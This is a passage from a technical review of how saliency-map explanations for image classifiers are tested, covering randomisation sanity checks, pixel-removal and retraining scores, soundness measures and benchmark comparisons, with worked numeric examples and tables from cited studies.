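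For the label test, the tester shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a second network of the same design with the shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained each such network until it had memorised the labels of more than 95% of its training pictures, although it could only guess on new ones. They then compared its maps of test pictures with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that stays the same cannot reflect the relationship between pictures and labels, because the second network could not learn that relationship from shuffled labels.

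The label test needs a control, because Woerl and colleagues found that networks retrained on the same true labels can also have quite different maps. Training another network on the true labels from a new random start would show how much of the change comes from retraining alone.

### Signed and absolute maps

Adebayo and colleagues used several measures to compare maps. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, and they calculated it on both signed and absolute values. Structural similarity compares patterns of brightness and contrast patch by patch. They also correlated histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of a map. To calibrate the measures, they compared real maps of 50 pictures with random noise, and every measure was within 0.005 of zero.

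Comparing maps by signed rather than absolute values can reverse the test's result. The three-pixel classifier's top layer multiplies the ReLU by −1 and pixel 3 by 0.5. For the image (0.8, 0.1, 0.4), its derivatives are (1, 1, 0.5), so gradient times input gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.2). If randomisation replaces the two weights with 0.7 and −0.6, the derivatives become (−0.7, −0.7, −0.6) and the scores (−0.56, −0.07, −0.24). By absolute value, both maps rank the pixels in the order 1, 3, 2, so the rank correlation is 1 and the method seems unaffected by the randomisation. With signs, the order reverses and the correlation is −1.

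For plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients of a logit, reversing the sign of every top-layer weight reverses the sign of the whole map. If random weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, each possible correlation between the original and randomised maps is as likely as its opposite, so the signed correlation averages zero over random draws. These methods therefore pass the signed weight test almost automatically, and a pass is weak evidence in their favour.

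Ignoring the sign of a correlation can also hide a change in the map. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, a 2026 comparison of vision models, randomises ten randomly chosen layers and scores the change as one minus the absolute value of the correlation, so the exact reversal in the three-pixel example would count as no change.

### What changed in 2018

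Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, which follows the gradient but also drops negative signals at every ReLU on the way back, hardly changed in the weight test, however many layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues used guided backpropagation to map a skeletal X-ray with a network trained to estimate children's ages, then with the same network given entirely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable. In the label test, the guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of a digit.

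Gradient times input and integrated gradients had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the absolute rank correlation, structural similarity and HOG correlation reflected this remaining similarity. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, as expected from the argument about signs.

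### Where the outlines come from

Even a correct gradient can resemble an edge drawing. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one small random filter across the picture, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. For example, suppose the picture is a single row of pixels, (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8), and each unit computes ReLU(−2 · pixel + next pixel). Where neighbouring pixels are equal, the ReLU's input is negative and the unit is off. Only the unit across the edge is on, because −2 · 0.2 + 0.8 = 0.4. The derivatives of the total with respect to the pixels are therefore (0, 0, −2, 1, 0, 0), and the map marks the edge although the network has learned nothing.

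This happens because each derivative depends only on which nearby units are on. That pattern is constant across an even surface and changes at an edge. Adebayo and colleagues suggest but don't prove that something similar happens in deeper networks. The map in the example correctly shows that the random network is sensitive to the edge. Since a random network can produce sharp outlines, they are no evidence of learning.

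Multiplying the gradient by the input is another way a picture's outlines can get into the map. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied ImageNet pictures by unrelated sets of random numbers in place of gradients, and the products still resembled each other. The effect is strongest when much of the picture is black. In a picture with 20 white pixels and 80 black ones, every product is zero at the black pixels, so the rank correlation between the absolute values of two such products averages about 0.98. If the signs are kept, the correlation averages zero.

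Integrated gradients with a black baseline correctly leaves a black background blank. A black pixel doesn't differ from the baseline, so it scores zero for every model, trained or random. The outline left by those zeros therefore doesn't show what the network learned.

### Noise gets the best score

The strongest theoretical objection to ranking methods by this test is in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, by Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022). For each patch of two maps A and B, structural similarity is

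(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each map in the patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Binder and colleagues prove that if the means are fixed and the covariance cannot be negative, the expected size of this number is smallest when the covariance is zero. A map of pure noise has zero covariance with any other map. They prove the same for rank correlation. A program that ignored the model and printed fresh random numbers each time would therefore get the best possible score in a test of dependence on the model.

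Rerunning the program on the unchanged network would reveal this, because the maps would differ as much as they do after randomisation. This control doesn't work for plain gradients, which are the same on every run. In deep networks, their values can vary from pixel to pixel almost like noise, so a low similarity after randomisation may come from this variation, from the loss of learned weights, or from both. The proof shows that the weight test cannot separate these causes, but it doesn't show that noise explains the 2018 results.

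### Randomising the top leaves a lot intact

Binder and colleagues also question whether maps should change much when only the top layers are randomised. The lower layers still compute the features they learned. If those features don't respond to a pixel, no later layer can, so a faithful map should give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation. In their pictures, uniform surfaces such as a lake or a lawn stayed irrelevant after they randomised the upper part of VGG16.

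Features that respond strongly also tend to stay important after a layer is randomised. Suppose a unit receives two groups with the same number of inputs, and every value in one group is at least ten times every value in the other. If the unit's new weights are random and the larger values make a positive total contribution, the chance that the smaller values contribute as much is at most about 3%. Residual networks preserve even more, because their skip connections carry values past the randomised layer. Randomising one late layer of ResNet-34 left the new logits strongly correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar.

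These arguments fit a disagreement between two tests. Guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients and integrated gradients in the weight test, but better when Binder and colleagues covered the regions that each map ranked highest. However, the arguments about intact lower layers cannot explain the X-ray example, because every weight in it was random.

### The task can hide a difference

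Maps made before and after randomisation may also be similar because both are correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. An untrained network may respond to the digit because it is the only thing there, and a trained one because it determines the label. ImageNet pictures, which often have one object in the middle, could have the same effect.

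They therefore designed tasks in which training should change what a correct map highlights. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, one from a group that included espresso and the other from a group that included baboons. The label depended only on the picture from the first group. With a ResNet18 fine-tuned to about 77% accuracy, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant picture, whereas with an untrained network both methods highlighted both pictures. In another task, they added shapes to images of digits, and the maps highlighted whichever of the two the network had learned to classify.

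These results refute the broad claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, because one clear case of dependence is enough. They don't show that the method is sensitive enough to reveal subtler changes, and the evidence consists of example maps. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the weight test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since both methods pass once the task is suitable.

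### The repaired tests of 2024

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to correct the problems with noise and layer order. They randomised the layers from the bottom up, which disrupts the features that all later layers depend on. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to chance after the first randomised layer in either order, but the maps changed more when randomisation started at the bottom. Starting there also produced clearer changes in maps from methods that had seemed almost unaffected, including guided backpropagation.

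Their "smooth" version of the weight test averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. With smoothing, gradient maps from before and after randomisation became more similar, while the similarity of guided backpropagation maps hardly changed. The largest gap in structural similarity between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18, so noise explains a modest part of the gap at this level of smoothing. Smoothing also changes the maps, so the test no longer applies to the ones people would use.

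The "efficient" version randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

score = (H after − H before) / H before

H is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values. It is low if most pixels have similar values and high if the values are spread over many bins. If 90% of the pixels fall in one bin and 10% in another, H is 0.33. If randomisation spreads them evenly over four bins, H rises to 1.39 and the score is about 3.3. This avoids similarity measures that give noisy maps better scores, but the histogram doesn't record where the values are. If randomisation changed a map of the three-pixel image from (0, 0, 0.5) to (0.5, 0, 0), the score would be zero even though all the importance had moved to a different pixel.

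The efficient test ranked guided backpropagation above plain gradients, the opposite of the 2018 result. It also usually ranked random maps lower than the original test did, though sometimes not last. Hedström and colleagues then checked how consistently each test responded to small and large changes to the images and networks. One of the new versions had the highest reliability score in all 16 comparisons, often by a small margin, and no version came close to a perfect score. Randomising the weights changed every saliency method's maps at least somewhat, so all the methods passed if the only requirement was that the weights have some effect.

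### Reading the test in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use many versions of the weight test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists randomising all the weights at once, one layer at a time, from the top down and from the bottom up. Readers can conclude little from a result unless they know which version produced it.

Saini and Manikandan (2026), in *FedXCrop*, used the top-down order on a MobileNetV2 network that identifies crop diseases from leaf pictures with 99% accuracy. These are the rank correlations with the original maps for 40 pictures of apple leaves:

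| Layers randomised | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier (top layer) | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Also the four blocks before it | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Whole network | 0.26 | 0.18 |

Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad "partly fails" and that much of its map comes from low-level image structure. The upper two rows don't establish this, because the lower layers still had their learned weights, so learned features as well as edges in the picture may have kept the maps similar. SmoothGrad's correlation fell sharply once more layers were randomised, and was close to Grad-CAM's when the whole network was. Their SmoothGrad maps also used absolute values, so changes in sign alone can't explain the fall.

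Grad-CAM drops quickly because, in this network, the weights it gives to the last feature maps are the classifier's own weights multiplied by a constant. Randomising the classifier therefore scrambles all of them at once. The table shows that Grad-CAM depends more directly on the top layer, but not that it is the more faithful method.

The similarity measure can also hide a change. Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, randomised all the weights of a small vision transformer for medical images. The model computes its own map by scoring patches of the picture, and he compared this built-in map with other methods on 28 pictures:

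| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

The built-in map hardly changed by cosine similarity, but its top-ranked patches overlapped with the original ones about as much as expected by chance (0.10). A shared positive average raises cosine similarity even when two maps are unrelated. For example, two unrelated maps whose values vary by 20% around the same average have a cosine similarity of about 0.96. Angelakis rightly warns against relying on this measure, but he also calls integrated gradients the most clearly sensitive method on every measure. In his table, it has the lowest cosine similarity but a higher overlap than the other three methods shown here, which indicates lower sensitivity.

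HOG correlation can mislead in a similar way. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole patches of similar colour, kept a HOG correlation of about 0.86 on two networks although their rank correlations were low. The patch boundaries come from the picture, so they stay in place while the scores inside them change. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of weather models, compares the trained model's maps with the random model's, and both with the input, to find out how much of the similarity comes from the input. It repeats the randomisation with five seeds so that the result doesn't depend on a single draw.

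### Optimised masks

There is less evidence about optimised masks. Adebayo and colleagues ran the top-down test on Fong and Vedaldi's method, but only plotted the results in an appendix.

Even a large change in the masks after randomisation would be hard to interpret, because the search can give different results when the model stays the same, as Bansal and colleagues found. That change should therefore be compared with the change after restarting the search on the same model. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, report that restarts make little difference to their method, SEAMS, which searches for a small mask whose kept pixels preserve a chosen output of the network. That would make a weight test of SEAMS easier to interpret, but stable masks alone don't show that the learned weights matter. The search is also less meaningful on a random network, because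 if the output barely depends on the picture, almost any mask preserves it and the penalty on area determines what remains.

### What a pass and a fail justify

A failure is most informative when the whole network is random and the maps still match in both order and sign. Such a map cannot help anyone find a mistake in what the model learned, because a model that had learned nothing would produce the same one. The similarity may instead come from the picture itself if the maps match only in absolute value, or from the learned features in the lower layers if only the top layers are random. The result applies only to the networks and tasks tested, since guided backpropagation did respond to training on the picture pairs.

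A pass means only that the weights affect the map. Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the test to detect whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Sarpong and Commey call the weight and label tests necessary but not sufficient. If a bug turned every map upside down, the rank correlation between the trained and random networks' maps would stay the same. Almost every score would be on the wrong pixel, but the method would still pass.

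## Testing whether the highlighted pixels drive the output

In a removal test, the tester covers the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how far the class probability falls. This would quickly expose a bug that reversed the ranking in every map, because the tester would cover the least important pixels first and the probability would hardly move. The deletion and insertion scores from the section on masks are the most common version of this test. They measure the network's real output, but they also depend on the fill, the shape of the covered area and the picture.

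### Running the test

The tester first chooses how many pixels to cover at each step and what to replace them with. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) covers 1.8% of the pixels at a time and replaces them with pixels from a heavily blurred copy of the image, to stay closer to natural images.

The tester then repeats the procedure with rankings that ignore the model, because a deletion score means little without a baseline. For the three-pixel classifier, the best possible score is 0.70, only slightly better than the average of 0.71 for a random order. A ranking from an edge detector is often harder to beat than a random one.

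A second fill shows whether the result depends on the first. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, did this for a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They covered patches in steps of 5%, using black and white values outside the range of the scans, or the darkest value in each scan. They also tried attention masking, which leaves a patch out of the transformer's attention computation, so that nothing has to take its place. These are some of the deletion scores (lower is better):

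| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout combines the transformer's attention weights across layers with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. When the patches were filled with black, a random ranking did about as well as any method, presumably because such extreme patches disturb the network wherever they are. Poolpol and colleagues say the same of fixed fills in general, but with white patches Grad-CAM beat the random ranking by 0.077.

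They prefer attention masking because it introduces no artificial brightness and separates the methods more clearly. The first reason is stronger, since a test can separate methods clearly and still rank them incorrectly. However, attention masking works only on transformers, and a network that wasn't trained with missing patches may still respond oddly when patches are removed.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) points out that the curves from different networks are not comparable if the networks differ in calibration, meaning how well their probabilities match how often they are right. For example, doubling the three-pixel classifier's logit never changes the predicted class, but it raises the deletion score for the ranking 1, 2, 3 from 0.70 to 0.80. Dividing each score by the probability for the uncovered image removes most of the difference, giving 0.86 with the original logit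 and 0.84 with the doubled one.

### Why a low deletion score is not enough

An adversarial mask can get an excellent deletion score. With the modified three-pixel classifier, which subtracts |x1 − x2| from the output, the ranking 1, 3, 2 now has the best (lowest) deletion score, 0.59 against 0.63 for the other rankings. Covering pixel 1 creates a contrast that lowers the output. The same ranking has the worst insertion score, again 0.59 against 0.63, but here higher is better. Restoring pixel 1 on its own creates the same contrast, so the probability doesn't rise. This is why testers report both scores, and why I-GOS without its smoothness penalty did well on deletion but badly on insertion.

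The two scores can also rank a method very differently on real networks. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) compared nine kinds of explanation on 200 pictures of birds, dividing each score by the full-image confidence. The maps from B-cos ViT, a transformer designed to produce its own explanations, had the second-best deletion score (14.7%) but by far the worst insertion score (36.9%, compared with 93.8% for the best method). *Keeping Parts Honest* argues that both scores reward maps that concentrate on the few most sensitive pixels. This puts the paper's own method at a disadvantage, because that method gives every pixel of a bird's wing or head the same value.

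Insertion and deletion scores are partly circular for a mask that an optimiser found by raising or lowering the class probability, because the test measures the same quantity that the search optimised. Trędowicz and colleagues tried several targets for their mask search, including the class probability and the network's internal representation of the picture. As expected, the class probability gave the best results, with 0.822 for insertion and 0.257 for deletion on a small vision transformer. Such scores show that the optimiser worked. Learning more requires a fill or a measurement that the search did not use, and Trędowicz and colleagues also test with a different fill.

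### How reliable the scores are

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested the scores used to judge saliency maps. They used one small network, trained on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy, and all 10,000 test pictures. They made maps with four saliency methods and an edge detector, then covered as many as 100 pixels, one at a time, with either the dataset's average colour or random colours. The first score was the average drop in probability when the top-ranked pixels were covered first, the second was the average drop when the bottom-ranked pixels were covered first, and the third was the correlation between each pixel's value in the map and the effect of covering that pixel alone.

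The best-scoring method depended on the fill colour and on which pixels were painted over first. With the top-ranked pixels first, gradient times input did best with the average colour and SHAP did best with random colours. Starting with the lowest-ranked pixels reversed the ranking of the methods, so the edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient times input came last. Tomsett and colleagues explain that edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting over such areas removes little information. Gradient times input and SHAP also produce negative scores, so for these methods the test started with pixels that supposedly counted against the class.

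The scores varied widely between pictures, but there were so many pictures that the averages were still precise. Tomsett and colleagues measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the methods rank in the same order for every picture and 0 if the order is random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any version of the scores was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. An engineer choosing a method for thousands of pictures can still use the average, but it is little help in deciding which map to trust for one patient's scan.

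Some of this variation probably arises because the network loses confidence in some pictures whichever pixels the tester covers, so the score partly measures how fragile the classification is. With a good map, covering the top-ranked pixels should cause a large drop and covering the bottom-ranked ones a small drop. If both drops measured the quality of the map, they would correlate negatively across pictures, but the correlations were positive for every method, from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. Subtracting the score of a random ranking for the same picture should remove much of the effect of this fragility. The tester can then report the spread of the differences and the share of pictures on which the map beat the random ranking.

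These results come from one network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as an illustration. Even so, later papers have been more cautious. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) still reports deletion and insertion but warns that they rely on images unlike any in the model's training data. It leaves out two other popular measures, average drop and average increase, because research has since found a flaw in them.

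### Removing and retraining

If the probability falls, the tester can't tell whether the pixels mattered or the network handles altered pictures badly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two explanations with ROAR (remove and retrain). They computed a map for every training and test picture, replaced the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. Because the new network was trained on filled-in pixels, a fall in its accuracy should mean that the altered pictures have lost useful information.

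ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.68% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 0.5% after random removal of 90% of the pixels. A network retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%. So about 63 of the 76 percentage points were lost because the original network had not been trained on such pictures, and the remaining 10% of pixels still contained most of the information needed to recognise the object.

Hooker and colleagues also made an artificial dataset with 16 features, of which only four were informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed features without retraining the model, but when they retrained it, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

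They then tested 18 variants of saliency methods on ImageNet and on datasets of bird and food pictures, training five networks on each altered dataset. Plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad did no better than random rankings. Two methods related to SmoothGrad did far better. These were SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients. Squaring without averaging helped only slightly.

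### What retraining measures

A new network can use different evidence from the old one. The earlier network learned min(2·x1, 1) + 0.5·x3 from pictures in which pixels 1 and 2 were always equal. A faithful map of that network ranks pixel 1 high and pixel 2 last. When ROAR removes pixel 1, the new network learns to use pixel 2 instead and accuracy stays the same, so the faithful map gets a bad score. A map that wrongly highlighted both pixels would get a better score, because removing both destroys the information.

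ROAR therefore measures whether a map finds the pixels that any network would need, which is a question about the data more than about the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a piece of information is removed. They argue that if accuracy does fall, the original network very likely used the removed pixels. The example shows why this doesn't always follow, and if accuracy doesn't fall, that is even weaker evidence about which pixels the original network used.

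The shape of the removed area also matters. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing pixels without using the model. On a set of bird pictures, removing half of the pixels at random left accuracy at 71%, while removing one random rectangle of the same total area left it at 28%. A network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a solid block can hide the whole bird. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, so part of these methods' advantage may come from the shape of their masks.

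Song and colleagues then blurred finished maps and ran ROAR again. Blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although it uses neither the model nor the picture and so cannot add information about the model. An earlier paper, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), had found that its maps scored below Grad-CAM on ROAR but matched it after smoothing.

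The blurring result could also arise because averaging neighbouring scores cancels noise, which makes the ranking more accurate without adding information. The rectangle is clearer evidence of a bias, since neither random mask has any information to recover. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the total variation of the masks alongside the ROAR score, so that readers can see when the smoother map scored better.

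### Cheaper and fairer versions

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the holes can also give away the answer. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map leads ROAR to remove the object, but the new network can read the answer from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score. In terms of information about the class, they show that

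information in the filled picture = information in the remaining pixels + information in the mask's shape − shape information that the filling hides

A test of the map should measure only the information in the remaining pixels, meaning what they add once the mask is known. If every removed pixel has the same special colour, the mask is fully visible, and all the information in its shape also counts towards the result.

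Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each hole with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the mask hard to detect. With this fill, the rankings depended less on whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first. Retraining hardly changed the results, so ROAD skips it and saves up to 99% of the computation. Skipping retraining also means that ROAD tests the original network, which answers the main objection to ROAR. But ROAD doesn't remove the bias towards smooth masks. When Song and colleagues repeated their blurring experiment with a version of ROAD that retrains, blurring improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

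*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) is a compromise between retraining the network for every map and not retraining at all. It fine-tunes the network once on pictures with random pixels missing, then uses this version to test every method. Because the random masks don't depend on any map, they can't leak its shape. The test then removes a random selection of the top-ranked pixels, never more than were missing during fine-tuning. For example, if fine-tuning removed up to 10% of a 10,000-pixel picture and a map marks 4,000 pixels as important, the test removes at most 1,000 of those 4,000 at a time.

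To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues degraded existing saliency methods with increasing amounts of randomness, so they knew the correct order in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier tests, while a plain removal score was sometimes better for completely random maps than for maps that matched the known answer. The check may be a little too easy, because adding randomness to a map usually also breaks up its mask, so a test that merely gave higher scores to smooth masks could also get the order right. F-Fidelity also relies on a fine-tuned network, which is still not quite the one being explained.

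### Support for wrong answers

Another test of a map is whether the same method could have justified a different answer. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) borrows two terms from logic for this. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it can't prove false ones. For saliency maps, completeness means that the highlighted pixels support a class the network considers likely. Soundness means that the method can't find pixels that support a class the network considers unlikely.

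High insertion scores show only completeness. In one example, a network was at least 99% sure that a small picture showed a bird and gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. An optimised mask for "bird" had an insertion score of about 0.90, but a mask for "frog" reached 0.71. The pixels that remained came from the bird picture, so the pattern of grey around them must have helped produce the high "frog" score. The search used a total variation penalty, which evidently wasn't enough to prevent this.

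Let p be the network's probability for a class on the full picture and g the insertion score of the map for that class. Leaving out small thresholds that stop tiny probabilities from dominating, the definitions are

completeness = min(g/p, 1)  and  soundness = min(p/g, 1)

The network gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 for one picture. Three maps for that picture had insertion scores of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.43, so their completeness was 0.97, 1 and 0.64. For the frog mask, p/g is almost zero. Gupta and colleagues take the worst value over all classes for each picture, then average over pictures. This requires a map for every class, but only during testing.

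They also propose a simple mask search that fills the covered area with pixels from another random picture instead of grey or blur. It did well on both measures and about as well as earlier mask methods on the usual scores. Total variation penalties and coarse masks improved soundness, which is a better reason to use them than making masks look natural.

Soundness helps catch artificial evidence, but it can also penalise real evidence. If a picture shows a large dog and a small cat, the network might give "dog" 0.90 and "cat" 0.05. A mask that keeps only the cat may raise "cat" to 0.90 because the dog no longer competes with it. The map highlights the right pixels, but its soundness will be low. The fill can also limit soundness. The black baseline gives the three-pixel classifier's class B a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.18 for the white image, so no ranking of the pixels can get a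 soundness above 0.69 for B. Low soundness therefore doesn't prove that the map is wrong, but it is a reason to look at the masks for the other classes.

### Covering patches while a robot works

When a model controls a robot, the tester can measure whether the robot completes its task. *GRAF-VLA* maps which image patches matter to Evo-1, a policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Each time the robot takes a new image, the test finds the top-ranked patches in it, removes them inside the vision encoder and lets the robot carry out the resulting movements. The table gives success rates in two sets of simulated tasks, Meta-World and LIBERO. The attention maps score each patch by the raw attention from the planned actions to that patch in the network's early layers.

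| Test | Random patches | Attention maps | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, top 10% removed | 65.8% | 35.4% | 18.8% |
| Meta-World, only top 30% kept | 12.6% | 22.8% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO, top 10% removed | 84.5% | 41.5% | 59.5% |
| LIBERO, only top 30% kept | 4.8% | 56.0% | 37.0% |

Removing a tenth of the patches did much more harm when they were selected using a map than when they were selected at random, so both kinds of map highlighted something the policy relies on. Which map was better depended on the tasks. GRAF-VLA's lead on Meta-World may also be partly due to tuning, because its settings came from a search that used the same kind of test with other random seeds, while the attention maps kept their published settings. The random control removes the same number of patches but not necessarily in the same arrangement, and arrangement made a large difference in the bird pictures.

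The rollouts also gave a different result from a simpler test of the same maps. That test measured only how much the next planned movements changed, and on Meta-World, removing the top 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of patches changed them more with the attention maps. The size of a change in movement doesn't determine whether the task fails, since even a small change can ruin it at the moment of grasping. Success rates are closer to what an engineer cares about, but they also depend on how well the robot recovers from errors.

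### The best method depends on the network and the images

The largest recent comparison here covers three networks and two kinds of image. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026), tested 11 methods on ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base and CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They used ImageNet and ten collections of medical images, and ranked the methods on six measures, including insertion, deletion and stability under small changes. These are average ranks for three of the methods (lower is better):

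| Network and images | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad | Sliding patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.67 | 4.50 | 4.00 |
| ResNet-50, CT scans | 7.78 | 5.78 | 6.67 |
| ViT-Base, ImageNet | 2.17 | 4.50 | 6.17 |
| ViT-Base, CT scans | 4.00 | 7.33 | 6.67 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 6.17 | 2.83 | 5.33 |
| CLIP, CT scans | 4.22 | 7.56 | 4.44 |

For ResNet-50, Grad-CAM was the best of 11 methods on ImageNet and the worst on CT scans. Across all the images, SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50 and second from last on ViT-Base. The CLIP model and ViT-Base share an architecture, so the differences between them suggest that training matters too. Kowsar and colleagues think gradients are less informative for CLIP because its training does not directly separate classes.

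A method can improve its average rank by being stable, even if it doesn't find the pixels that drive the output. On ViT-Base with ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score (0.525) but a worse deletion score (0.138) than a variant of integrated gradients (0.068). The paper's text gives Grad-CAM's average rank in this setting as 3.33, but its table gives 2.17, so small differences in rank deserve little weight. The benchmark includes only images that the network classified correctly, so its results don't show which methods explain errors well.

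Some methods have an advantage because they are given the class to explain. Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each class, whereas attention maps are the same for every class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three MRI classes, using absolute gradients, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far below the 0.512 of a random ranking. The last layer's attention weights scored 0.407. Grad-CAM's lead therefore depended on class information. That information is useful to someone asking why a scan was classified as malignant, but not to someone who only wants to know which parts of the scan the network uses at all.

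## Testing maps where the right answer is known

Nobody knows in advance which pixels an ordinary network uses, so testers who cover pixels in a photograph can compare the map only with the change in the network's output. Some researchers therefore design the data or the network so that they know which pixels the network uses, and then check whether the map highlights them.

### A digit and an uninformative square

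In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each picture has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, stacked vertically in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square with two diagonals, which carries no information about the class. Networks trained on these pictures reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the uninformative block changed almost none of their predictions.

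Even so, gradient maps highlighted both blocks, for a ResNet18 and for a simple fully connected network. Shah and colleagues suspected that the map of one picture also shows where the digit appears in other training pictures, which they call feature leakage. To check, they trained new networks on a version of the dataset with the digit always on top. The new maps highlighted the digit but not the square. The square still had its sharp lines, so those lines alone can't explain why the earlier maps highlighted it.

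The three-pixel classifier behaves similarly. For the image (0.6, 0, 1), its gradient is (1, 1, 0.5). Pixel 2 is black and adds nothing to the output, but it scores as high as pixel 1 because the classifier responds to brightness in either place. The gradient correctly shows that brightening pixel 2 would raise the output, and is misleading only if read as a list of the evidence in this image. Gradient times input gives (0.6, 0, 0.5), which fixes the problem here but would not in BlockMNIST, where the uninformative block also contains white pixels.

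Shah and colleagues also prove a result about a simplified dataset in which each input consists of d blocks. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains a signal that identifies the class, and the rest contain only faint noise. For a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer, they show that some classifier with the largest possible margin (meaning its lowest confidence on any example is as high as possible) has an equally large gradient on every block in the first half and a zero gradient on every block in the second. Its gradient map therefore shows where the signal can occur, but not where it is in a given input. The theorem doesn't show that training always finds such a classifier, but in an experiment with ten blocks of one number each, trained networks with 10,000 hidden units did behave this way.

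Adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit in BlockMNIST, and only the block with the signal in the simplified data. The reason is visible in the simplified data, where the signal is +1 or −1 in one of five places and the other four contain 0. An ordinary network can add up the five numbers, but an attacker who may change each number by 0.35 can shift that sum by 1.75, which is enough to reverse the answer. A network can resist the attack by responding only to numbers more than 0.35 away from zero, which makes its slope zero in the four empty places. Shah and colleagues leave open whether something similar happens in networks trained on photographs.

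### Comparing the top pixels with the bottom ones

For real photographs, they used a variant of remove-and-retrain called DiffROAR, which compares both ends of a map's ranking:

DiffROAR = accuracy with only the top k% of pixels − accuracy with only the bottom k%

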